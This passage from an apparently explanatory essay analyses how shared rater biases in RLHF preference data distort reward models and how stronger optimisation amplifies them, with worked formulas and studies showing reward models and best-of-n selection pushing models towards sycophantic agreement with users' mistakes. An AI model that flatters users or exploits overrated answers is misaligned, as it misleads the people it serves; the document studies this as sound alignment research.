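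This may have happened on the Arena in 2025, when Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The Arena's operators later complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chen and colleagues found that this version fell in the rankings once they adjusted for style and tone. This drop would be expected if Meta had tuned the model's style to please voters, but the adjustment can't show how good its answers were.

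Researchers could separate the three causes by changing what raters know. Giving raters a reliable answer key should remove the mistakes they make because they can't check an answer, and they would no longer need to treat length or confidence as a sign of accuracy. If they still prefer longer or more confident answers, they probably like those features for their own sake. Telling raters that length is unrelated to accuracy in a particular set of answers should make them rely on it less, but it wouldn't help them find an error such as a wrong date.

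### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's judgement can also change from one hour to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that strain at work, such as repeated exposure to distressing material, makes raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If raters make a fraction f of their judgements in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a supportive answer by δ, the average chance rises by f · δ, which is 3 percentage points when f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points.

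Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift. Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than its size suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Their ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has no data from raters. Evidence of fatigue comes from other kinds of labelling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person who labelled 200 images and whose accuracy was nearly perfect for about the first 120, then fell sharply. The researchers chose this person because of the decline, and average accuracy across all labellers was 95%.

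Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who classified 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Working speed didn't explain the decline in agreement. The later batches overlapped with university deadlines, and the students labelled the same tweets days or weeks apart.

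Falling agreement shows that ratings became less consistent, but not that they became biased in a shared direction. Fatigue would add systematic error if tired raters relied more on an answer's length or confident tone to avoid the effort of reading closely. Researchers could test this by checking whether length predicts choices better late in a session than early on.

### Disagreement and shared error

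Two people can disagree about an answer without either being mistaken. One wants blunt criticism of a business plan and the other wants encouragement. Conversely, raters can agree and all be wrong, as with the robot hand. For rater i and answer y, a single rating has four parts:

rating = V(y) + b(y) + dᵢ(y) + ε

Here b(y) = H − V is the error that raters share, dᵢ(y) is the lasting difference between rater i and the average, and ε is the random variation from one occasion to the next.

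Asking the same people twice gives an estimate of ε. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements of AI answers after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent. Asking many people about the same answers gives an estimate of how much dᵢ varies. Neither method reveals b, because every rating contains it.

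To measure the error that raters share, a study needs a standard that doesn't depend on them, such as a known correct answer, a careful check by experts or the later result of following the advice. To find its cause, researchers should also change one feature at a time and assign the versions to raters at random. Few studies do all of this. Hosking and colleagues had an independent check, but their instructions changed the content along with the tone. The Arena has many votes but no independent measure of which answers are right.

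Lasting disagreement needs a different test, because dᵢ could reflect either a person's values or a mistake that only some people make. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. They consider many of these disagreements reasonable, since political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, but they treat the long runs of identical labels as a fault in the process.

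One way to tell differences in values from mistakes is to give raters who disagree the same evidence, with enough time to consider it, and ask them again. If they disagreed about a fact, their ratings should move closer together, but someone who wanted encouragement for a business plan may still want it after seeing the sales figures. The same test could help with the invalid moral claims on the Arena, which have no answer key. If voters still preferred the flattering reply after hearing the other person's side of the story, it would be harder to call their preference a mistake.

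## How a shared bias in ratings enters the learned reward

How much raters' mistakes distort a reward model depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that a fraction P of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that each recorded choice has a chance e of being the opposite of what the rater meant, perhaps because of a misclick. A recorded vote for A is either a correct vote for A or a flipped vote for B, so A's share of the recorded votes is

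P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 80% and e is 20%, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. The flips multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead as long as e is below one half. The main drawback is the need for more data. In a close contest, finding the winner with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at e = 20% as it would without flips, and 25 times as many at e = 40%.

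Developers who know e can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of direct preference optimisation that does this. If L(A, B) is the training loss when the data show A beating B, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) · L(A, B) − e · L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on the unflipped choices when averaged over the random flips. The denominator is zero at e = 50%, because the labels then contain no information. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

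*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment on how much random error a reward model can tolerate. The researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark where guessing scores about 50%. The models scored 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. A random label is right half the time, so randomising three quarters of the labels corresponds to an error rate of e = 37.5%.

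### Mistakes that follow a feature

Suppose raters overrate answers that agree with the user. A correct answer is better than an agreeable wrong one by q points on the Bradley-Terry scale, but raters give the agreeable answer a bonus of 0.5. The chance that they choose the correct answer falls from σ(q) to σ(q − 0.5).

| Lead of the correct answer (q) | Raters who choose it without the bias | Raters who choose it with the bias |
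|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 82% |
| 1 point | 73% | 62% |
| 0.3 points | 57% | 45% |

The bias reverses the order only when the correct answer leads by less than the bonus. In those cases, collecting more ratings makes the majority more likely to favour the wrong answer. When 55% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a majority of 11 raters will favour the correct one 37% of the time, by chance. With 101 raters this happens 16% of the time, and with 1,001 it happens less than once in a thousand.

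The correction for random flips doesn't help here, because it assumes the same error rate everywhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that noise in real preference data depends on the prompt, with complex or ambiguous prompts causing more disagreement. Suppose raters choose as they should in 90% of comparisons and reverse their preferences in the other 10%. If 80% of them should prefer an answer in the second group, only 20% do. Correcting for a uniform 10% error rate would change that 20% to 12.5%, which is further from the correct 80%.

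Even a small shared shift in ratings changes the learned reward. In the earlier example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, strain at work made raters 3 percentage points more likely to choose a supportive answer. If they would otherwise have been evenly split, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the supportive answer 0.12 higher than the alternative. If 95% would otherwise have chosen it, the same shift adds 0.95 to its lead, because each percentage point corresponds to a larger reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model as preferences approach 100%.

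If strained raters tend to favour certain comforting phrases, the reward model may reward those phrases wherever they occur. It can also exaggerate the raters' bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added particular features to answers and measured how strongly each one predicted human and reward-model choices on the same pairs. Reward models can turn a modest correlation in human labels into a stronger preference, which adds model error in the same direction as the rater error.

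### When the learned reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a condition for a reward model to favour agreement with a user who is wrong. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For each pair with one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

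B = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

Answers that the starting policy gives more often count for more in the average. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the difference in learned reward between any two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Averaging this difference over all the pairs gives B, so B equals the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If B is positive, agreeing answers get the higher average reward.

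If raters prefer the agreeing answer by 62 to 38 in every pair, the log-odds are log(62/38), or about 0.5. Agreeing answers then score about half a point higher on average, and training that selects for high scores can amplify this advantage.

This bias favours whatever the user believes, so balancing the data between two sides of a political debate won't remove it. B could be positive for users on both the left and the right.

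Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose that 90% of them are ordinary and beat correcting answers 62% of the time. The other 10% are so fawning that they win only once in 200 comparisons, which gives log-odds of −5.3. Overall, agreeing answers win 56% of comparisons, but

B = 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × (−5.29) ≈ −0.09

Raters' rare but strong dislike of fawning answers outweighs their common but mild preference for agreement, so counting how often they choose the agreeing answer can give the wrong sign for B.

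Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers for which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. But they also prove that agreeing answers lead by at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)) if every preference probability, actual or fitted, lies between δ and 1 − δ and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average. With δ = 10% and ε = 2 percentage points, the 62-to-38 preference still guarantees a lead of about 0.27.

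The researchers then measured the lead in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's stance and 64 that were accurate. The answers meant to be accurate had the higher average reward on most prompts, and the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, for instance by making the agreeing ones more encouraging, and the study didn't control for length or tone.

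Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This would fit the strong preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena, where voters write the prompts, although a liking for flattery would explain that too.

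### The dispute over label noise

Neural networks can learn from very unreliable labels, which some people see as a reply to Yudkowsky's argument about raters' errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. With 100 added, about 10 of the random labels were right by chance, so about 11 labels in 101 were correct, yet the best network recognised 91% of new digits.

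Another experiment used 20 noisy labels for each clean one, with some wrong digits appearing more often than others. The networks performed almost as well as with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), an optimist about AI asks a pessimist why Yudkowsky predicts that biased human ratings would lead to everyone's death, rather than just make a system perform slightly worse, as noisy labels do.

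The usual explanation is that the networks did well because the correct label was still the most common. A classifier outputs the label to which it assigns the highest probability. If 20% of the images of a 1 are labelled 7, it can learn to assign some probability to 7 and still output 1 every time. If most of them are labelled 7, it will learn to output 7.

When raters compare two answers, the condition is that most of them prefer the better one. This fails if most raters miss a serious fault, as with the robot hand, or if the bias against the better answer outweighs its advantage in quality. But the condition can hold, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiment on common misconceptions, where crowdworkers usually chose the truthful reply.

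The digit experiments differ from human ratings in two other ways. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong labels depend on the digit but not on the individual image, whereas raters' errors depend on features of each answer and so can be concentrated in particular kinds of answer. A minority of mistakes may also leave a classifier's output unchanged, because it gives a single label, but they do change the score a reward model gives. With the half-point bonus for agreement, a correct answer that should lead by one point leads by only half a point. The correct answer still scores higher, but a small advantage elsewhere, such as a friendlier tone, could now put the wrong answer ahead.

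*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares random and predictable errors. The researchers trained simple classifiers, some as supervisors and others as students, on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features in the representation, while the students could use all of them and could therefore reproduce their supervisors' mistakes exactly.

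Students trained on a supervisor's labels did little better than the supervisor and agreed with its labels more often than the labels were correct. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels to make them exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these did much better than the labels they had learned from. When the researchers added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the students averaged out those errors but kept the predictable ones, and so ended up about as accurate as the original labels.

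The researchers also tested full language models, training a larger student model on labels from a smaller supervisor. The student usually closed about 20% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels. When every question included the supervisor's answer, which made that answer trivial to copy, the student closed only 0.2% of the gap.

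Some evidence supports the optimist's view. In the main experiments of the same paper, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. Some of the shared mistakes probably weren't copied, since the same questions can be hard for both models. But the researchers warn that this result may not hold when people supervise more capable systems, because such systems may be very good at imitating human judgements.

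### Why the learner can't simply subtract the bias

If a learner knew the bias, it could subtract it from the ratings. The difficulty is in learning the bias from the ratings themselves.

Suppose a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with a user and one that corrects the user, and picks the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.5. If v is how much better the agreeing answer is by the rater's own values, and b is the rater's bias towards agreement, then

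v + b = 0.5

| Value of agreeing over correcting (v) | Bias towards agreement (b) | Share of agreeing choices |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| −0.5 | +1 | 62% |

The first row describes a rater who values agreement, and the last row describes one who values correction but is easily flattered. An assistant that wants to serve the rater should agree with the first and correct the second. A million more comparisons would measure the 0.5 more precisely, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from the rater's values and how much from susceptibility to flattery.

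Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of values and a planner, the process that turns values into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every set of values can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the values and always produces the observed actions.

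Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action they value most.
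- The person values not doing what they do, and the planner always picks the action they value least.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these explanations contain almost nothing more. A realistic explanation must also describe each bias and its strength in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer, but they don't prove this part.

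They do prove that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If someone's behaviour fits certain values and a planner that pursues them, it also fits the reversed values and a planner that works against those reversed values. Turning one explanation into the other takes little more than two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gives the true explanation a very short name.

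In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, though her aims are opposite. Looking at how she reached the decision could show which aim she has, but only if we could tell which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

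People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some into the learner. RLHF already assumes that raters are more likely to choose the answer they value more, which is a normative assumption. Under that assumption, the learner accepts the first row of the table.

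### Modelling mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considers a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any situation. Even then, working out what the person wants would be an unsolved problem. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour lets a machine imitate people, but to do better than people it also needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano concludes that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought", because it determines where the machine should act differently from people.

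Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict new human choices. If a developer succeeds in removing raters' bias towards agreement from a reward model, the model will predict biased raters' choices less accurately and so do worse on the test.

Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about human error can work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people fall short of their goals is probably as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

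### Adding assumptions and evidence

One response is to use what psychologists already know about bias. Models of human choice include a reliability coefficient, also known as the rationality parameter, which researchers usually keep fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it when a comparison appears to involve a known bias, and finds that this improves reward learning even when the detection of bias is imperfect.

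Lowering the parameter gives a suspect comparison less weight. This can limit the effect of a bias, but as long as the parameter is positive, the comparison still favours the answer the rater chose. If nearly every comparison of a certain kind has the same bias, there may be no good comparisons to correct it.

Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that assumed the student cared too much about short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

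Developers can also collect a small amount of data that they trust more. Suppose that ordinary raters overrate one kind of answer by 2 points and that experts recheck 500 of these answers. If the differences between the two sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 3, their average will estimate the bias with a standard error of 0.13. Developers can then subtract this estimate from a much larger set of ordinary ratings for the same kind of answer. This works only if the experts don't share the bias and the rechecked answers resemble the rest.

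*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this kind of problem. Each simulated answer has 20 features, and a fixed set of weights determines its true value. A biased teacher labels the answers using slightly different weights, and the researchers control the size of the difference. They can compare the teacher's labels with the truth because they created both, whereas with real answers someone has to decide whose judgement to trust.

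Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias by observing the same agent in many tasks. They simulated agents that moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small reward nearby. The learner had to infer each agent's goals from its movements. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner was given the agent's goals in some tasks or that the agent's planning was close to optimal.

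The researchers measured success by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred goals. Averaged over all the agents, the planner earned between 85% and 90% of the maximum when the learner inferred the bias. It earned 67% when the learner assumed every agent was optimal, and 80% when the learner allowed for random errors. When the researchers left out the starting assumption of near-optimal planning and gave the learner no known goals, the planner earned less than 3%.

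These figures come from neural networks that only approximated how an agent plans. For an agent that planned optimally, the learned models earned about 87%, while an exact model of its planning earned 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the methods available in 2019. The assumption that an agent plans the same way across tasks is also less plausible for people, who may be overconfident about deadlines and too cautious about money.

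A learner can get more evidence by changing the person's situation instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who reason correctly from a distorted experience of what happens to them. If the distortion never changes, a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, however long the learner watches. With confirmation bias, the distortion depends on what the user currently believes. The paper proves that a learner can then detect the bias by withholding all rewards for a while and watching how the user responds. This method can fail when the distortion is constant.

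## How selecting for high scores amplifies the bias

Choosing the option with the highest score introduces an error even when none of the scores is biased, because its score is probably partly due to luck. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

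### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company is choosing between three projects, none of which would earn anything. Its estimates are right on average, but they scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest of the three estimates will be $0.85 million too high on average. With four projects the average overestimate is $1.03 million, and with ten it is $1.54 million.

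*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this happens in general. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased. So the selected option's average overestimate can't be negative, and it is positive whenever errors can change which option is selected.

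The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but only slowly. If the three projects are worth −$1 million, zero and $1 million, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by $0.54 million on average. The 2006 paper gave this overestimate as $0.22 million, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

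The effect of selection also depends on whether the options share their errors. If a company overestimates the amount of oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks too good, but the ranking of the plans may not change. Smith and Winkler show that selection adds no overestimate when two equally good options have exactly the same error. Systematic errors in human ratings usually aren't shared by all answers. For example, a liking for agreement raises the scores of only the agreeing answers.

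In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements on the instructions they would have replaced.

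### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name Goodhart's Curse. An AI that searches for the highest proxy score will tend to find outcomes whose score is well above their true value, even if the proxy is right on average. This happens even if the AI isn't looking for mistakes in the proxy, because an overrated outcome ranks above an equally good one that is scored correctly. A larger search also finds larger overestimates, so an error too rare to matter in ordinary use can determine which outcome the AI chooses.

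The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent chooses between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a losing action about 90% of the time. Choosing the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random would lose $5. Human ratings could have the same weakness if raters' errors are largest for bad answers they can't check.

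Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. He also describes a case in which the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution and picking the highest proxy score is still the best strategy.

### Why independent noise only disappoints

Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus random noise. The noise averages zero, is equally large for every answer and has nothing to do with the answer's true value. If both the true value and the noise are normally distributed, then among answers with proxy score p,

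average V = E[V] + (p − E[V]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise))

E[V] is the average true value of all answers, and Var is the variance (the standard deviation squared). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately for other kinds of noise if the noise is small and bounded.

If true value and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true value. The table shows the average results when both have a standard deviation of 1 and the average answer has a value of zero.

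| Answers compared | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The overestimate grows with every row, but the true value grows too. With perfect ratings, the best of 1,000 answers would have a value of 3.24, so the noise removes about 30% of the possible improvement. A larger search still never does worse than a smaller one, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that if true value falls as the proxy rises, either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or something other than noise is causing the fall.

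The formula also works reasonably well in practice. Hu and Tang compared each round's winning rewrite with the average rewrite from that round, first on the questions used to choose it and then on new ones. The fraction of the winner's advantage that remained on the new questions differed from the formula's prediction by 0.06 on average across nine settings. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the advantage remained.

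*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, optimising the proxy can work against the goal, as the next section explains. Errors can also depend on the true value, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

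### Noise can be checked, but shared bias remains

Smith and Winkler recommend dealing with the optimizer's curse by adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. In the table's last row, someone who knew the two variances would estimate a true value of 2.29 from a proxy score of 4.58. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where such knowledge would come from.

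The other way is to rescore the winner on new data. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

Fresh ratings correct for luck, but not for a bias that raters share. If the first group of raters overrated an answer because it flattered the user, a second group will probably do the same.

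*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem. An analyst fits a straight line to the results of past treatments and picks the treatment at the top of the range, where the line is highest but there is little data. That treatment's real effect is zero, but the line can overestimate it by an arbitrarily large amount. This happens even though the line is accurate on the historical data, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst used separate data for fitting and evaluation. The error comes from the shape of the line, so it doesn't average out.

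### How training reweights answers

RLHF doesn't pick a single winner, but it has a similar effect on the whole range of answers. The optimised policy introduced earlier comes from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. For one prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

sum of π(y)R(y) − (1/β) · sum of π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

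subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The usual method for such problems is to add a term λ · (sum of π(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − (1/β) · (log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + βR(y) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer, so π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(βR(y)). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives another proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well. If π* is this policy and Z is the average of e^(βR) over the starting policy's answers, the quantity being maximised equals (1/β) · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the quantity is largest only when π = π*.

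Only the product of β and R matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Whether a given β is strong or weak therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues use this formula to work out which traits training will spread. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user's mistake, and 0 if it doesn't. Their theorem is

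share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βR)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A trait becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur with high values of e^(βR) among those answers. The formula holds because training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βR)/Z. The trait's share after training is then the average of g · e^(βR)/Z, and subtracting its original share leaves the covariance divided by Z.

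For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result is easier to use as odds:

odds after = odds before × M₁/M₀

M₁ is the average of e^(βR) among answers with the trait, and M₀ is the average among those without it.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake and the other 70% correct it. Suppose also that every agreeing answer has a learned reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, which is roughly the gap a reward model learns when raters prefer agreement 62 to 38. Then M₁/M₀ = e^(0.5β).

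| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

The raters chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, but at β = 10 the model nearly always agrees with the mistake. If the starting policy had given the two kinds of answer equally often, training at β = 1 would have matched the raters' 62%. Above β = 1, the policy becomes more one-sided than the raters were.

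The usual measures of progress would all improve. Raising β from 0 to 10 increases the average learned reward by about a third of a point. If the same raters compared the new model with the old one, they would prefer the new model's answer 58% of the time. But the share of answers that endorse the mistake more than triples.

Random error in the scores doesn't have this effect. If it raises and lowers scores regardless of whether the answer agrees with the user, it multiplies M₁ and M₀ by the same factor, so their ratio and the share of agreeing answers stay the same. A bias towards agreement changes the ratio because it affects only one of the two groups. Subtracting half a point from the reward of every agreeing answer would restore the balance, but only if the developers could detect agreement reliably, which is also a difficulty for the countermeasures discussed later.

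Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is small when the starting policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, for instance because the model is confident of the facts. But the shift can still become large as β increases. If 1% of the starting policy's answers agree with the mistake, that share rises to 7% at β = 4 and 60% at β = 10.

### Average scores and top scores

When β is small, e^(βR) is close to 1 + βR, so the trait becomes more common if answers that have it get a higher reward on average. The bias statistic B measures this average gap in reward and therefore predicts the effect of mild optimisation. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the direction of change.

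Shapira and colleagues construct an example of such a reversal. In a version with the two groups swapped, every correcting answer scores 1, 99% of agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining 1% are so persuasive that they score 3. If 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with the mistake, the share of agreeing answers changes as follows.

| β | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
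| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 93% |

As selection for high scores gets stronger, the few answers that raters badly overrate eventually outweigh all the others, though they may be hard to find in an ordinary sample. A developer who tested only β = 1 would miss this effect and conclude that training had halved the problem. The average scores would support that conclusion, since correcting answers lead by 0.97 points.

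The opposite can also happen. In the original version of the example, a few excellent corrections with very high scores reverse an early rise in agreement. Whether more optimisation helps therefore depends on which kind of answer gets the top scores, which can vary by prompt.

### The same effect in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, as noted earlier, multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). Shapira and colleagues use this to show that

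share after selection − share before = n · Cov(g, u^(n−1))

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny gap can matter as much as a large one. If agreeing answers always score higher than correcting ones, the system returns a correcting answer only when all n draws are correcting. When 30% of answers agree with the mistake, the share of agreeing answers after selection is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

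This is 76% for n = 4 and over 99% for n = 16, whether the gap is half a point or a hundredth of a point.

In practice the two groups' scores overlap, because answers also differ in clarity, detail and many other ways. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the agreeing group's average is still 0.5 higher. Agreeing answers then make up 41% of those selected for n = 4, 50% for n = 16 and 60% for n = 100.

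RLHF gives the same shares with this overlap as without it, but we need to compare it with best-of-n at a similar KL divergence from the starting policy. At β = 1, RLHF has a KL divergence of about 0.5, and its share of agreeing answers is 41%. That share is almost the same as for best-of-4, which has a KL divergence of 0.6. At β = 4, RLHF's KL divergence is more than 8, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. The 76% share under RLHF therefore results from much stronger optimisation.

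Best-of-n also can't make any trait more than n times as common as it was. If one answer in a thousand exploits a serious flaw in the ratings, best-of-16 will return such an answer at most 1.6% of the time. The formula for RLHF has no such limit. If those answers score three points higher than all the others, they make up 99% of answers at β = 4. Actual training might never reach that share, because the algorithm has to sample a rare answer before it can reinforce it.

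### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in learned reward predicts how behaviour changes. Some of their prompts were factual questions with an added hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Challenges produced slightly more of these cases than hints did.

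The researchers then divided the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did. For each prompt, they drew answers from another language model, this time without telling it to agree or correct, and used the reward model to pick the best of n. As n increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second.

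This result supports the step from learned reward to behaviour. It wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers that a different model wrote under explicit instructions. But they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose the answers, so a link between the two was likely. The experiment also can't show whether the gap arose because raters liked agreement or because the reward model mispredicted their ratings.

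Agreeing with the user isn't always a mistake in these prompts either. In one of three examples that the researchers picked at random, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Answering "blue" agrees with the user without endorsing a false belief.

The researchers also compared a model trained with reinforcement learning to the version it started from, and the trained model agreed with users more often. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-n results, where only the amount of selection varied, because it comes from a single pair of models and the training could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. In the best-of-n results, selection also reduced sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model scored corrections higher.

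## When further optimisation lowers the true value

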